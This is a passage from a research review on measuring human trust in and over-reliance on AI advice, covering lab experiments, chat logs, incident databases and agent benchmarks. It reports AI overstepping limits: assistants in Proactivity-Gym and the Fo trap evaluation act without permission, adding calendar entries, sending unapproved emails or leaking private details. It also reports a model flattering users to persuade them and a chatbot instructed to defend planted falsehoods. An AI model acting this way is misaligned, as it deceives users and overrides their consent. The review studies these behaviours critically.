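The third experiment, with 450 people, shows that people can get better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer they gave, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent among participants without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent. Their *d*′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection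 theory, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for participants without payment or feedback.

Since the chatbot was right or wrong at random, people could not use its record to judge whether to believe its next answer. They probably improved because they thought harder, or because they learned from feedback to be suspicious of obvious answers. Their accuracy also rose on questions without the chatbot, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

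### Questions chosen because the AI fails

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people an assistant that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could answer or say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on online text would probably invent answers about them.

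In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult one. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Across the experiments, the AI also lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent among participants who were not paid for accuracy, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, the AI raised the average from 30 to 76 out of 100.

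Financial incentives helped a little. In the fourth of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. When the AI was available, paid participants declined to answer 8 percent of the questions and got 16 percent right, compared with 2 percent and 11 percent for unpaid participants. Under these rules, paid participants with AI would still lose an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it would lose about 3 cents. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined to answer about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

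Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what participants could have known. They didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and they may have previously used assistants that answer such questions well. When the researchers tried three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

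Suppose an assistant correctly answers 90 of the 100 film questions people usually ask it, and its 10 wrong answers look no different from the right ones. Someone who knows this should accept every answer unless they have good reason to be more confident in their own. If researchers test this person on six of the 10 questions the assistant gets wrong, the person will get all six wrong, and so will someone who would believe any machine about anything. The test gives both people the same score, even though only the first person's trust is based on the assistant's accuracy.

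Questions chosen in this way can show what share of an AI's errors people accept, but not how common those errors are in ordinary use. If people accept 90 percent of wrong answers, an assistant that is wrong 2 percent of the time will mislead them about twice in 100 questions, and one that is wrong 30 percent of the time will mislead them 27 times. Whether they should trust either assistant less also depends on how often they would be right without it.

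Researchers could fix this by adding questions that the AI answers correctly, to see whether people accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. They could also compare the AI's score on ordinary film questions with the score people expect. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right.

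### Changing the presentation

Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues also tested presentation. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a message that named one answer as correct. In the final trial, both versions gave the same wrong answer. The conversation persuaded 42 percent of the students who had it, while the message persuaded 17 percent of those who saw it.

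Without feedback, presentation affected how often the assistant persuaded students, but its accuracy did not. The bare message persuaded 19 percent of students if the assistant had always been right and 16 percent if it had always been wrong, while the conversation persuaded 38 and 48 percent, respectively. With feedback, accuracy mattered too. The bare message persuaded 25 percent of students after a good record and 6 percent after a bad one.

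Conversation changes the style of an answer, but it also gives people reasons that can help them judge it. During the first four conversations without feedback, students accepted right answers much more often than wrong ones. With bare messages, they accepted 25 percent of right answers and 32 percent of wrong ones when the assistant disagreed with them. Conversation made people easier to persuade overall but also gave them a better chance of noticing a mistake. It mainly helped people who were already confident. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that someone 90 percent sure of their own answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, while for someone 50 percent sure the difference was about one point.

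Flattery may also have helped the model persuade people. When the model flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of success were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and varied how conversational it was. The assistant gave them false information, including that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational, though this style did not make its information any more accurate. Liao and Sundar attribute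 the extra trust to people feeling less like they were dealing with a machine, which people tend to think of as mechanical and unable to make subjective judgments.

The experiment also tested ways to make people check the information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong, some had to click a button that checked it, some could click the button if they wanted to, and some had neither. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, but they may have been more skeptical to begin with. The people who had to click therefore provide better evidence that checking itself reduced trust.

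All the information was false, so anything that lowered trust would have looked like an improvement. A good checking tool should also raise people's trust in correct answers, or at least not reduce it. Testing this would require a second group whose assistant gave accurate advice in the same two styles.

Confident wording is another way to change presentation without changing the answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual people saw difficult geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They relied on the AI about 65 percent of the time on average when the opening was confident, and tended to rely on it even more when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is".

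Rathi and colleagues combined this with how often language models are wrong when they sound certain. They define

overreliance risk = Pr(person relies | confident wording) × Pr(answer is wrong | confident wording).

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong in 11.3 percent of its confident English answers, and people relied on confident English wording 66.3 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 7.5 percent risk that a confident answer is wrong and a person relies on it. The risk is higher in Japanese, at 11.7 percent, because the model's confident answers were wrong more often and people relied on them more.

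Multiplying the two rates assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. This had to be true in the experiment, because participants never saw the answers, but people who see a full answer might find a reason to doubt it. The error rates also come from a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects rather than from the geography questions.

The measure doesn't account for how often a model sounds confident. Suppose two models each have a risk of 10 percent, but one uses confident wording in 80 percent of its answers and the other in 10 percent. In 100 answers, people would accept about eight confident wrong answers from the first and one from the second. The measure also doesn't count right answers that people reject, so someone who looked everything up would have a risk of zero despite getting no benefit from the model.

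Relying more on confident answers makes sense if they are more often right. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used confident wording, so its tone was a weak sign of accuracy. The two Llama models that Rathi and colleagues tested were about equally accurate whatever their tone, so anyone who trusted them more when they sounded certain was responding only to presentation.

### Warnings and disclosed limitations

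Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments read a similar warning, which said that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In Experiment 2, 89 percent still adopted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong every time. Everyone saw the warning, so there is no way to know whether they would have trusted the assistant even more without it.

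*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings about using language models for health information. Some of the 500 participants saw only a standard disclaimer. The others read a series of cards about particular risks, either general or specific to health, and some of them also read about why language models produce such errors. All participants then watched the same five prepared conversations with a chatbot.

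The cards lowered trust moderately (*d* = −0.45), and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But overall they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading the cards than similar people who had seen only the disclaimer. Those who knew less lost more trust but gained no confidence.

Greater confidence would not have shown that people made better decisions, because among participants who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood language models least were more confident about when to rely on them. Zhou and colleagues also did not measure whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Seeing the cards changed whether people preferred to use a chatbot for medical questions and for help with an impairment or condition, but they still preferred chatbots to search engines for emotional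 companionship. People may therefore have become more selective about tasks, but this does not show that they could recognize a wrong answer.

Trusting an AI system less can be very different from getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and people who reject its answer find the right one themselves half the time.

| | Right answers people follow | Wrong answers people follow | Final score out of 100 |
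|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 80% | 86.5 |
| Warning that lowers all trust | 70% | 60% | 78.5 |
| Warning that helps people spot errors | 90% | 60% | 87.5 |

Both warnings reduce over-reliance by the same amount, so a trial that tests people only on the chatbot's wrong answers would show no difference between them. But the general warning makes people worse off overall. It would help only if the chatbot were inaccurate enough. If the chatbot answered only 40 of the 100 questions correctly, for example, lowering all trust would raise people's score from 44 to 46.

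*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes a trial in which 418 British adults rated an AI's predictions, some right and some wrong, about 15 images of skin lesions. Some people first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the prediction. Only this disclosure reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. It did not reliably affect how closely their trust in the system as a whole matched that performance. The set of images people saw made much more difference than what they had read beforehand.

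A warning could bring users' average trust closer to an AI's accuracy just by lowering trust overall. Suppose someone rates their trust in every prediction at 80 out of 100, and the AI is right 70 percent of the time. A warning that takes 10 points off every rating would make the average match the AI's accuracy, but the person would be no better at telling which predictions are wrong. To detect an improvement in that ability, researchers would have to check whether ratings fell more for wrong predictions than for right ones.

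Participants' ratings also did not become steadily more accurate over the 15 images. They never found out which lesions were cancerous, so, like the students without feedback, they gained experience with the AI without learning how good it was.

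## What conversation records and simulated users can show

Experiments with people are slow, and a company may replace its assistant before the results appear. Suitable participants can also be hard to find. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied how doctors use AI advice on diagnoses, but had only 20 doctors for each version of the experiment. When they repeated the work with a real language model, they gave science questions to laypeople because they could not easily recruit more doctors.

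Evaluators therefore look for evidence that is easier to collect. Companies store many conversations, public databases list cases in which AI caused harm, and a language model can simulate a user in thousands of conversations. To show that trust is justified, this evidence would have to establish what users expected of a system and whether the system deserved their trust.

### Replies in real conversations

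Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people reply to chatbots outside the laboratory. They used ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers keep their ChatGPT conversations. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

A language model then labeled each user message. "Checking" means asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" "Challenging" means disputing the answer or proposing a different one. "Accepting" means carrying on without visibly doing either, with or without expressing agreement. The model set aside about a quarter of the pairs, for example because the chatbot had made no checkable claim. Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the remaining answers.

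The labels are imperfect. One person reviewed 200 examples of each label and agreed with 81 percent of the "accepting" labels, 89 percent of the "checking" labels and 92 percent of the "challenging" labels. If the 81 percent rate held for all of the roughly 263,000 "accepting" labels, about 50,000 of them would be wrong. Some of those messages may be checks or challenges that the model missed, so the true rate of scrutiny could be well above 28.7 percent.

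Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for phrases that invoke an outside authority, such as research or experts. They found such phrases in 31.9 percent of the answers that users could have checked, but a web address in only 1.33 percent. In a sample of about 20 matches, only two thirds really invoked an authority. Correcting for this would reduce the 31.9 percent to about 21 percent, still about 16 times the share with a web address.

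Users may have seen more sources than these figures suggest. Perplexity keeps its sources separate from the answer text, but the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no separate place for them. The 1.33 percent is therefore better read as a description of the saved text than as the share of answers that users could verify.

Users scrutinized answers with a web address more than other answers. After allowing for differences such as topic and length, the odds that a user would check such an answer rather than accept it were 1.7 times as high, and the odds of a challenge were 1.9 times as high. This does not show that links make people suspicious, because a user who already doubts a chatbot may ask it for a source, receive a link and keep arguing.

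### What a transcript leaves out

The man with the sore calf would not appear in these data, because Biswas and Lin could include an answer only if the user wrote back. Their data therefore exclude any answer that ends a conversation, although it may be the one the user acts on.

Suppose he had replied, "Thanks, what can I take for the pain?" The model would probably have labeled this as accepting. He might have believed the chatbot completely, or doubted it and called a clinic a minute later. KFF's March poll suggests that such follow-ups are common, and most would not show up in the conversation.

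The records also do not show whether each answer was right. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. One group of users questions 15 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. Another group questions 6 of the wrong answers and 24 of the right ones. Both groups have a scrutiny rate of 30 percent, but the first catches most of the mistakes, while the second does no better than if it had picked answers to question at random. Researchers could tell the groups apart by having experts grade a sample of the answers, at least on topics where experts agree.

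An average also hides large differences between conversations. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five usable exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned more than 70 percent of the answers. These highly skeptical conversations made up 14.0 percent of those where people wanted technical help, but only 5.2 percent of those where they wanted help with writing. A user who had just questioned an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of that gap reflects differences between conversations. Within a single conversation, the estimated gap ranges from about −3 to +8 points, depending on the method.

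Users may challenge a chatbot often because they are wary or because it keeps making mistakes. Conversations about technical help may contain so many challenges because users find out quickly when a suggested fix fails. A fall in scrutiny would be just as ambiguous, since it could happen because the chatbot improved or because its users became careless.

### Signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard use

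Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, dealt with the missing answers by planting the errors themselves. They asked 77 people to use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They put false statements in the chatbot's instructions, including 11 about the article and 20 about the trip, and instructed it to defend them if anyone objected. For these two tasks, they measured over-reliance by the share of the false statements that ended up in a person's work.

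A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, copy and paste. The researchers cut these logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and compared the groups' levels of over-reliance. When planning the trip, people who relied too much typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit what they pasted. People who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text. In the ranking task, people who relied too much returned to the chatbot before placing each item, while others read its answer once and then finished the ranking themselves.

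Some people who over-relied hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted its answer anyway. Biswas and Lin's method could count that question as scrutiny. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure offers little protection if its defense of a wrong answer is as fluent as the answer itself.

These signs could be useful because software can detect them while a person is still working. Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could then step in only when necessary, instead of interrupting everyone. But they gave each person one over-reliance score per task and applied it to every stretch of that task, so they did not link a particular paste to a particular mistake. They also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that their pay might be cut if they did not take the work seriously.

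Copying a paragraph that contains errors also raises the score automatically. With an accurate chatbot, the same person would have copied correct statements and saved time. Rapid pasting is therefore a sign that someone isn't checking the chatbot's answers, but it isn't evidence that they should be. A fair test would include people whose chatbot had no planted errors, to measure how often the software would warn them needlessly.

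### Incident reports

Researchers can also look for over-reliance by counting the cases in which it did harm. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI of all kinds. Using each entry's title and description, the models labeled whether people had trusted the AI without adequate checking or supervision. All three labeled the same 147 entries, or 11 percent, as cases where people had.

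One of the researchers also labeled 100 entries by hand without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on 78. The published figures imply that the models marked 37 of the 100 as over-reliance, and that the researcher agreed on 26 of those and marked 11 of the other 63. If the same proportions held for the whole database, about 310 entries, or 23 percent, would involve over-reliance. The estimate is rough, but it shows how much the count depends on who labels the entries. The researchers consider the labels good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims.

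The larger problem is that an incident enters the database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and reports it. Better labels would not fix this. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin mention, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted invented legal authorities generated by AI. Mistakes like this are easy to discover because other people in a court case look up the authorities. But if the man with the sore calf became seriously ill, his doctors might never hear about the chatbot.

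Suppose over-reliance causes 1,000 harmful mistakes in legal work and 1,000 in medical decisions at home. If people report 5 percent of the legal mistakes and 0.5 percent of the medical ones, the database will contain 50 legal cases and 5 medical ones. The difference comes only from how often people report mistakes, but a reader might conclude that over-reliance is ten times as common in legal work.

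Trends in incident reports are also hard to interpret. If reported cases double while people use AI four times as much, the number of cases per use has halved, assuming people report the same share of cases. News coverage may also make people more likely to recognize and report a case. The database would contain almost no cases of under-reliance, because hardly anyone files a report about a patient who ignored good advice. Incident reports are useful for finding kinds of harm to test in experiments, but not for estimating how many users trust AI too much.

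### AI judges of trust

Some evaluators use simulated users instead of real ones. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which tests assistants that start useful work before anyone asks for it. An assistant spends seven to ten simulated days helping a simulated user with something like shopping or research. Fixed rules determine what the user approves, and a language model writes the user's replies. Each user has three versions, which differ in how much they let the assistant do without permission.

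Two language models then read the history of the interaction and rate the assistant from 1 to 5 on how understandable, competent and reliable it seems, how attached the user would be to it, and how much faith the user would have in it in new situations. The trust score is the average of these ratings. One of the two models also writes the user's replies.

The judges' scores correlated at 0.89, so they mostly agreed on which runs deserved more trust. But two models' scores can agree because both models miss the same things, just as a questionnaire can be consistent without being valid. The ratings do not directly measure human trust, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

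Across the assistants tested, the trust score correlated at 0.70 with how well the assistant did its tasks, but at only 0.23 with whether it respected the user's wishes about acting alone. Claude Opus 5 received a trust score of 4.25, although what it did without asking matched those wishes in only 52 percent of tasks.

People seem to care more about permission. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to read accounts of assistants at work over a simulated week and imagine being the user. In one account, the user tells the assistant always to ask before adding anything to the calendar, and on Day 4 it adds a study session without asking. The sessions were always suitable. On average, participants' trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant stopped following such instructions, and rose by only 1.27 points when one started following them again.

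This loss of trust is reasonable, because the user had stated one contract about the work and another about permission, and the assistant broke the one about permission. Participants also treated some breaches as worse than others. When the user wanted to approve everything, participants chose an assistant that asked first over one that did better work without asking in 68 percent of comparisons. When the user had told the assistant to go ahead, participants chose an assistant that followed this instruction but did incomplete work only 15 percent of the time.

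Oh and colleagues conclude that the AI judges are too tolerant of such breaches. They may be right, but the judges and the participants rated different material. The judges saw assistants whose work ranged from poor to good, so competence could easily affect their ratings. In the accounts that participants read, the work was always correct and permission was the main thing that varied. Having the judges rate those same accounts would test the conclusion more directly.

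A judge that predicted people's ratings perfectly would still predict only their attitude. People trust an assistant more when it is more conversational, as Liao and Sundar found, even if what it tells them is false, so a perfect judge would give that assistant a higher score. A company that used the score to improve its assistant could make it more appealing without making it more trustworthy.

### Counting broken limits

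In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) use "trust" in a quite different sense. An assistant keeps the user's trust, in their evaluation, if it does nothing the user has not agreed to. They work at Wajo AI and evaluate the company's own assistant, Fo, which sends email, shops and makes calls for its user.

One study tested AI assistants with traps in a simulated world of businesses and people. In one trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft email they haven't approved, and the assistant should ask before sending it. In others, the assistant could put something the user said privately into a group email. Each trap has a matching task in which the assistant should send the message or share the detail, so an assistant can't do well by refusing everything.

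Fo avoided a violation in 94 percent of its runs on the traps. Three language models with the same tools but only basic instructions did so in 59 to 75 percent of their runs, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, did so in 74 percent. On the matching tasks, Fo did what it should have done 91 percent of the time, compared with 94 to 95 percent for the three models.

The 94 percent measures trustworthiness under particular contracts. It can't measure trust because no real person was using the assistant. Fo would get the same score whether all its customers thought it was infallible or none would give it access to their email. The score would still be useful to a researcher who had separately asked customers how often they expected Fo to overstep.

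The evaluation's result also depends on the simulated user behaving well. When Fo decides to send an email that nobody requested, its safeguards often work by holding the message and asking the user, who can say no. The simulated user answers from a prepared statement of what the user wants, but Olieslagers and colleagues still found that 11 percent of its decisions were wrong. They excluded the 32 runs in which such a mistake changed a grade. A real user who is busy, or who has come to trust Fo, might approve the message without reading it. Under the evaluation's definition, that would not be a violation, because the user agreed.

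The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often violations happen to real users, which depends on how often traps occur. A 6 percent failure rate means about one violation in 830 errands if one errand in 50 contains a trap, and about one in 83 if one in five does. The company designed both the assistant and the traps. In some situations that the safeguards did not cover, such as accepting a meeting for the user, Fo did no better than it would have without them. The researchers chose their main comparison before running the test and plan to release the tasks, so outsiders should be able to add their own traps.

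### Predicting trust from past interactions

If software could estimate how much a person trusts an assistant from their past interactions, researchers would not need to keep asking. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. When a language model gave people arguments for its answer if their trust was low and against it if their trust was high, their accuracy at those moments rose from 58 to 68 percent. Choosing which arguments to give required knowing how much each person trusted the model.

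Participants answered 30 questions each. After every question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then tried to predict these ratings in five ways, such as from the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. One method updates an estimate of trust after each answer:

new estimate = *r* × *outcome* + (1 − *r*) × old estimate,

where *outcome* is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* determines how much the latest answer counts. For example, if *r* is 0.3 and the old estimate is 0.5, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.65 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.05.

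On 900 interactions not used to develop the methods, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.25 to 0.51, so even the best method accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in trust. The methods were also poor at finding moments when trust was especially high or low. None scored above 0.5 on F1, which combines the share of these moments that a method finds with the share of the moments it flags that are correct. A method would score 0.5 if it found half of these moments and half of its flags were correct.

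These conditions were favorable because the software and the participants both had information about whether every answer was right. In an ordinary conversation, often neither would have it. The wording of people's messages might provide other clues, but researchers would still have to compare the predictions with what people report.

Using such predictions to evaluate trust is also circular. All five methods rely on how often the AI has been right, so the trust they predict will fall when the AI gets worse, but real users' trust may not. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback followed an always-wrong assistant about as often as an always-right one. An evaluator who replaced those people with predictions based on accuracy would be assuming that trust follows accuracy, which the evaluation was supposed to test.

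Simulated users built from language models could fail in a similar way, because a model may recognize a wrong answer that would fool most people. Researchers could check this by using simulated users to repeat experiments already done with people. If the simulated users came to distrust the always-wrong assistant without feedback, they would be noticing mistakes that the students missed, and an evaluation that used them would make the assistant look safer than it is.

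## Judging reliance when the right answer is uncertain

To count how often people rely on AI advice rightly or wrongly, researchers need a right answer to compare the advice with. Scans provided that answer for the nurse's patients. A social worker deciding whether a child is in danger may never get an answer that clear, and a man who asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife certainly won't. Even when there is a record of what happened, it may be evidence about a different question from the one the person was asking.

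### When the record measures the wrong thing

Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, use the term "outcome measurement error" for the gap between what a decision-maker cares about and what an AI predicts. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial cares about risk to society, which nobody can observe directly. An AI tool predicts something that courts record, such as whether the defendant will be rearrested. Young people are rearrested more often, so the tool tends to rate them as high-risk. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider young people less culpable. If police then rearrest the defendant, the usual measure counts the release as under-reliance, although the judge may have agreed with the prediction but disagreed about how much it mattered.

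Guerdan and colleagues describe the same problem in child welfare. A tool used in Allegheny County predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers say they override it partly because they have to judge whether the child is safe now.

A modest number of wrong labels can reverse the conclusion about whether a user relies on an AI appropriately. Suppose a social worker classifies 1,000 reports as dangerous or not, and the recorded outcome is wrong for about 100 of them. The AI learned from similar records and repeats their errors, so its advice matches the record 90 percent of the time whether or not the record is right. The social worker rejects 10 percent of the advice that is actually correct and 60 percent of the advice that is actually wrong.

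| The record is | The AI's advice | Reports | Is the advice sound? | She rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Matches the record | 810 | Yes | 81 |
| Right | Contradicts the record | 90 | No | 54 |
| Wrong | Matches the record | 90 | No | 54 |
| Wrong | Contradicts the record | 10 | Yes | 1 |

According to the record, the AI gives 900 right answers and she rejects 135 of them, so her under-reliance rate is 15 percent. But 54 of those rejections were correct, and her true under-reliance rate is 82/820, or 10 percent. The record also shows her doing worse than the AI, with 82 percent of her final answers right compared with 90 percent of its advice. She is actually right on 84.6 percent of the reports, and the AI on 82 percent. A manager who trusted the record would tell her to follow the AI more often, and her decisions would probably get worse.

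Random clerical mistakes would have a different effect, because an AI cannot learn to repeat them. If the AI were actually right about 90 percent of the reports, her measured under-reliance would be 10.6 percent, close to the true figure. Her measured over-reliance would be 65 percent instead of the true 40, because 81 cases in which she accepted correct advice would count as over-reliance. Evaluators therefore need to know what kind of errors their labels contain as well as how many.

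Past decisions can also change the outcomes an AI learns from, which Guerdan and colleagues call an intervention effect. If a social worker investigates a dangerous family and the family gets help in time, the record shows a family with serious problems and a child who came to no harm. A tool trained on many such cases will underestimate the risk to similar families. If the next social worker investigates one of these families and prevents harm, they will seem to have ignored a correct prediction of low risk.

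Sometimes the outcome is missing altogether. A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan. If an AI recommends approving 100 applications and a loan officer refuses 30, the bank can find out how many of the other 70 were bad loans, but not how many of the 30 applicants would have repaid. It can therefore count the officer's over-reliance on advice to lend, but not her under-reliance. The 70 approved applicants are a poor guide to the 30, because she may have refused the 30 over something she learned in an interview that the AI didn't have. Guerdan and colleagues report that people's decisions look better in such data once researchers account for these missing outcomes, known as the selective labels problem.

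Laboratory studies largely avoid these problems by asking people to predict things like house prices or the nutrients in a meal, so measures that work well there may mislead in a court or a bank. Guerdan and colleagues worry that organizations will read every override as under-reliance and press their staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing. They want researchers to find out whether people override a tool because they doubt its prediction or because they think it should predict something else. Researchers could ask the judge to estimate the chance of another arrest before deciding. If her estimate matches the tool's and she releases the defendant anyway, she isn't under-relying on its prediction.

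### Right answers with wrong explanations

An AI can also give the right answer with a bad explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six of the birds. Its explanation either described the bird's features or showed three similar photographs, and some explanations did not fit the species the AI had named. A test beforehand divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

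Bad explanations led people to reject good advice more often. When the AI was right and a non-expert had been wrong, the non-expert switched to the AI's answer 91 percent of the time if the three photographs given as an explanation fitted, and 65 percent of the time if they did not. Experts switched 56 and 40 percent of the time, respectively.

Photographs that did not fit the AI's answer also helped experts reject bad advice. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, experts kept their own answer 57 percent of the time if the photographs did not fit, but only 29 percent if they did. An explanation that is faithful to a mistaken answer can make the mistake more convincing. Written descriptions had no significant effect of this kind, and non-experts hardly ever kept a right answer against wrong advice, whatever the explanation.

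The usual measures count following correct advice as a full success, even if the person now believes a false reason for it. This may not matter to someone who only wants a bird's name, but it matters to a student. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style. Wrong explanations made them worse at the task, both while they used the AI and afterwards without it. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) call this kind of harm a misinformation effect.

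People may not notice when a correct decision comes with a flawed explanation. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), earlier research found that most people in this situation try to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the decision. Counting correct decisions doesn't measure whether people understand the right reasons for them. To detect the harm, researchers would have to ask people why the answer is right, or test them later on new cases.

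### Conversations and partly right answers

Most reliance measures come from experiments in which an AI gives one answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* that these measures fail for language models, for three reasons.

One difficulty is that people use language models in conversation, where there may be no clear moment of decision. If the chatbot had first asked the man with the sore calf whether he had exercised recently, he might have settled on a strained muscle before the chatbot suggested it. Comparing the chatbot's final advice with his final answer would miss the question's influence.

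Reliance is also hard to judge when a long answer is partly right and a user adopts only some of it. Suppose a chatbot's travel plan contains ten statements, two of them wrong. One user deletes the two wrong statements, while another deletes two right ones. Both have kept 80 percent of the plan, but only the first has relied on it well. The seriousness of the errors matters too, since a wrong museum closing time is a nuisance and a wrong visa rule could ruin the trip.

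Finally, people use the same model for many purposes, and a good result means something different in each. They can check a program by running tests, but they have no equivalent test for a poem, a eulogy or advice about a marriage.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance at several levels, for example by checking how closely a person's text matches the model's words, sentences and topics. They also propose tracking reliance from one turn of the conversation to the next. These measures would show more about how people use a model, but similarity alone can't show whether people kept the right parts. The researchers also recommend recording whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions, how confident they become, how much they learn and, when the advice is personal, their mood and stress.

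Their most far-reaching proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome instead of by the model's answer. Reliance is then appropriate if the person relied on the model and got the result they wanted, and it is over-reliance if they relied on the model but didn't get that result. It is under-reliance if they didn't rely on the model and missed a result they could only have got by relying on it. Researchers can check the result at once for a factual question, but may have to wait days or weeks for advice or a plan.

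This lets researchers study advice that nobody can mark as right or wrong, but luck can again affect whether reliance counts as appropriate. If the man with the sore calf has a clot that dissolves by itself, his two days on the sofa count as appropriate reliance. Fok and Weld raised the same objection to judging reliance by outcomes.

The definition of under-reliance is also stricter than that of over-reliance. Researchers have to know that the model would have helped before they can call someone under-reliant, but they can call someone over-reliant just because things went badly, even if the result would have been as bad without the model. A person who follows good advice on applying for jobs during a recession and finds no work would count as over-reliant. Asking what would have happened otherwise in both cases would be fairer, but it requires a comparison group.

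### Following personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Some of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75 percent of these later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* says the follow-up came two weeks after the conversation, and that 60 percent followed the advice even when the problem was severe and the stakes were high.

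Following the advice did not seem to make people happier. Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. If the goal was greater well-being, much of this reliance would be excessive under the outcome definition.

The trial is good evidence that people readily act on personal advice and that the average benefit to their well-being was small at best, but it doesn't show who relied too much. Someone who wanted to know how to ask for a raise may have got the raise without any lasting change in mood, and two weeks is a short time to judge a change of career. The advice may also have helped some people and hurt others, which an average would hide. To find out who relied too much, researchers would need to ask participants beforehand what they hoped to achieve, then compare their success with that of similar people who had no advice.

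### Dependence over time

Reliance can do harm even if every answer is right. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own judgment, learning and autonomy. Each can make the other worse, but either can occur alone. A lawyer who files one citation invented by a chatbot has over-relied without being dependent. Someone who can no longer write a difficult email without a chatbot may be dependent even if all the emails are good.

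Suppose the nurse's hospital buys an AI that is right about 98 percent of patients, and she sensibly follows it every time. Two years later, her accuracy without it has fallen from 72 to 60 percent. A measure that scores one decision at a time would show almost nothing wrong. Whether the loss matters depends on what she still needs the skill for, such as working when the system is down or noticing when it starts to fail.

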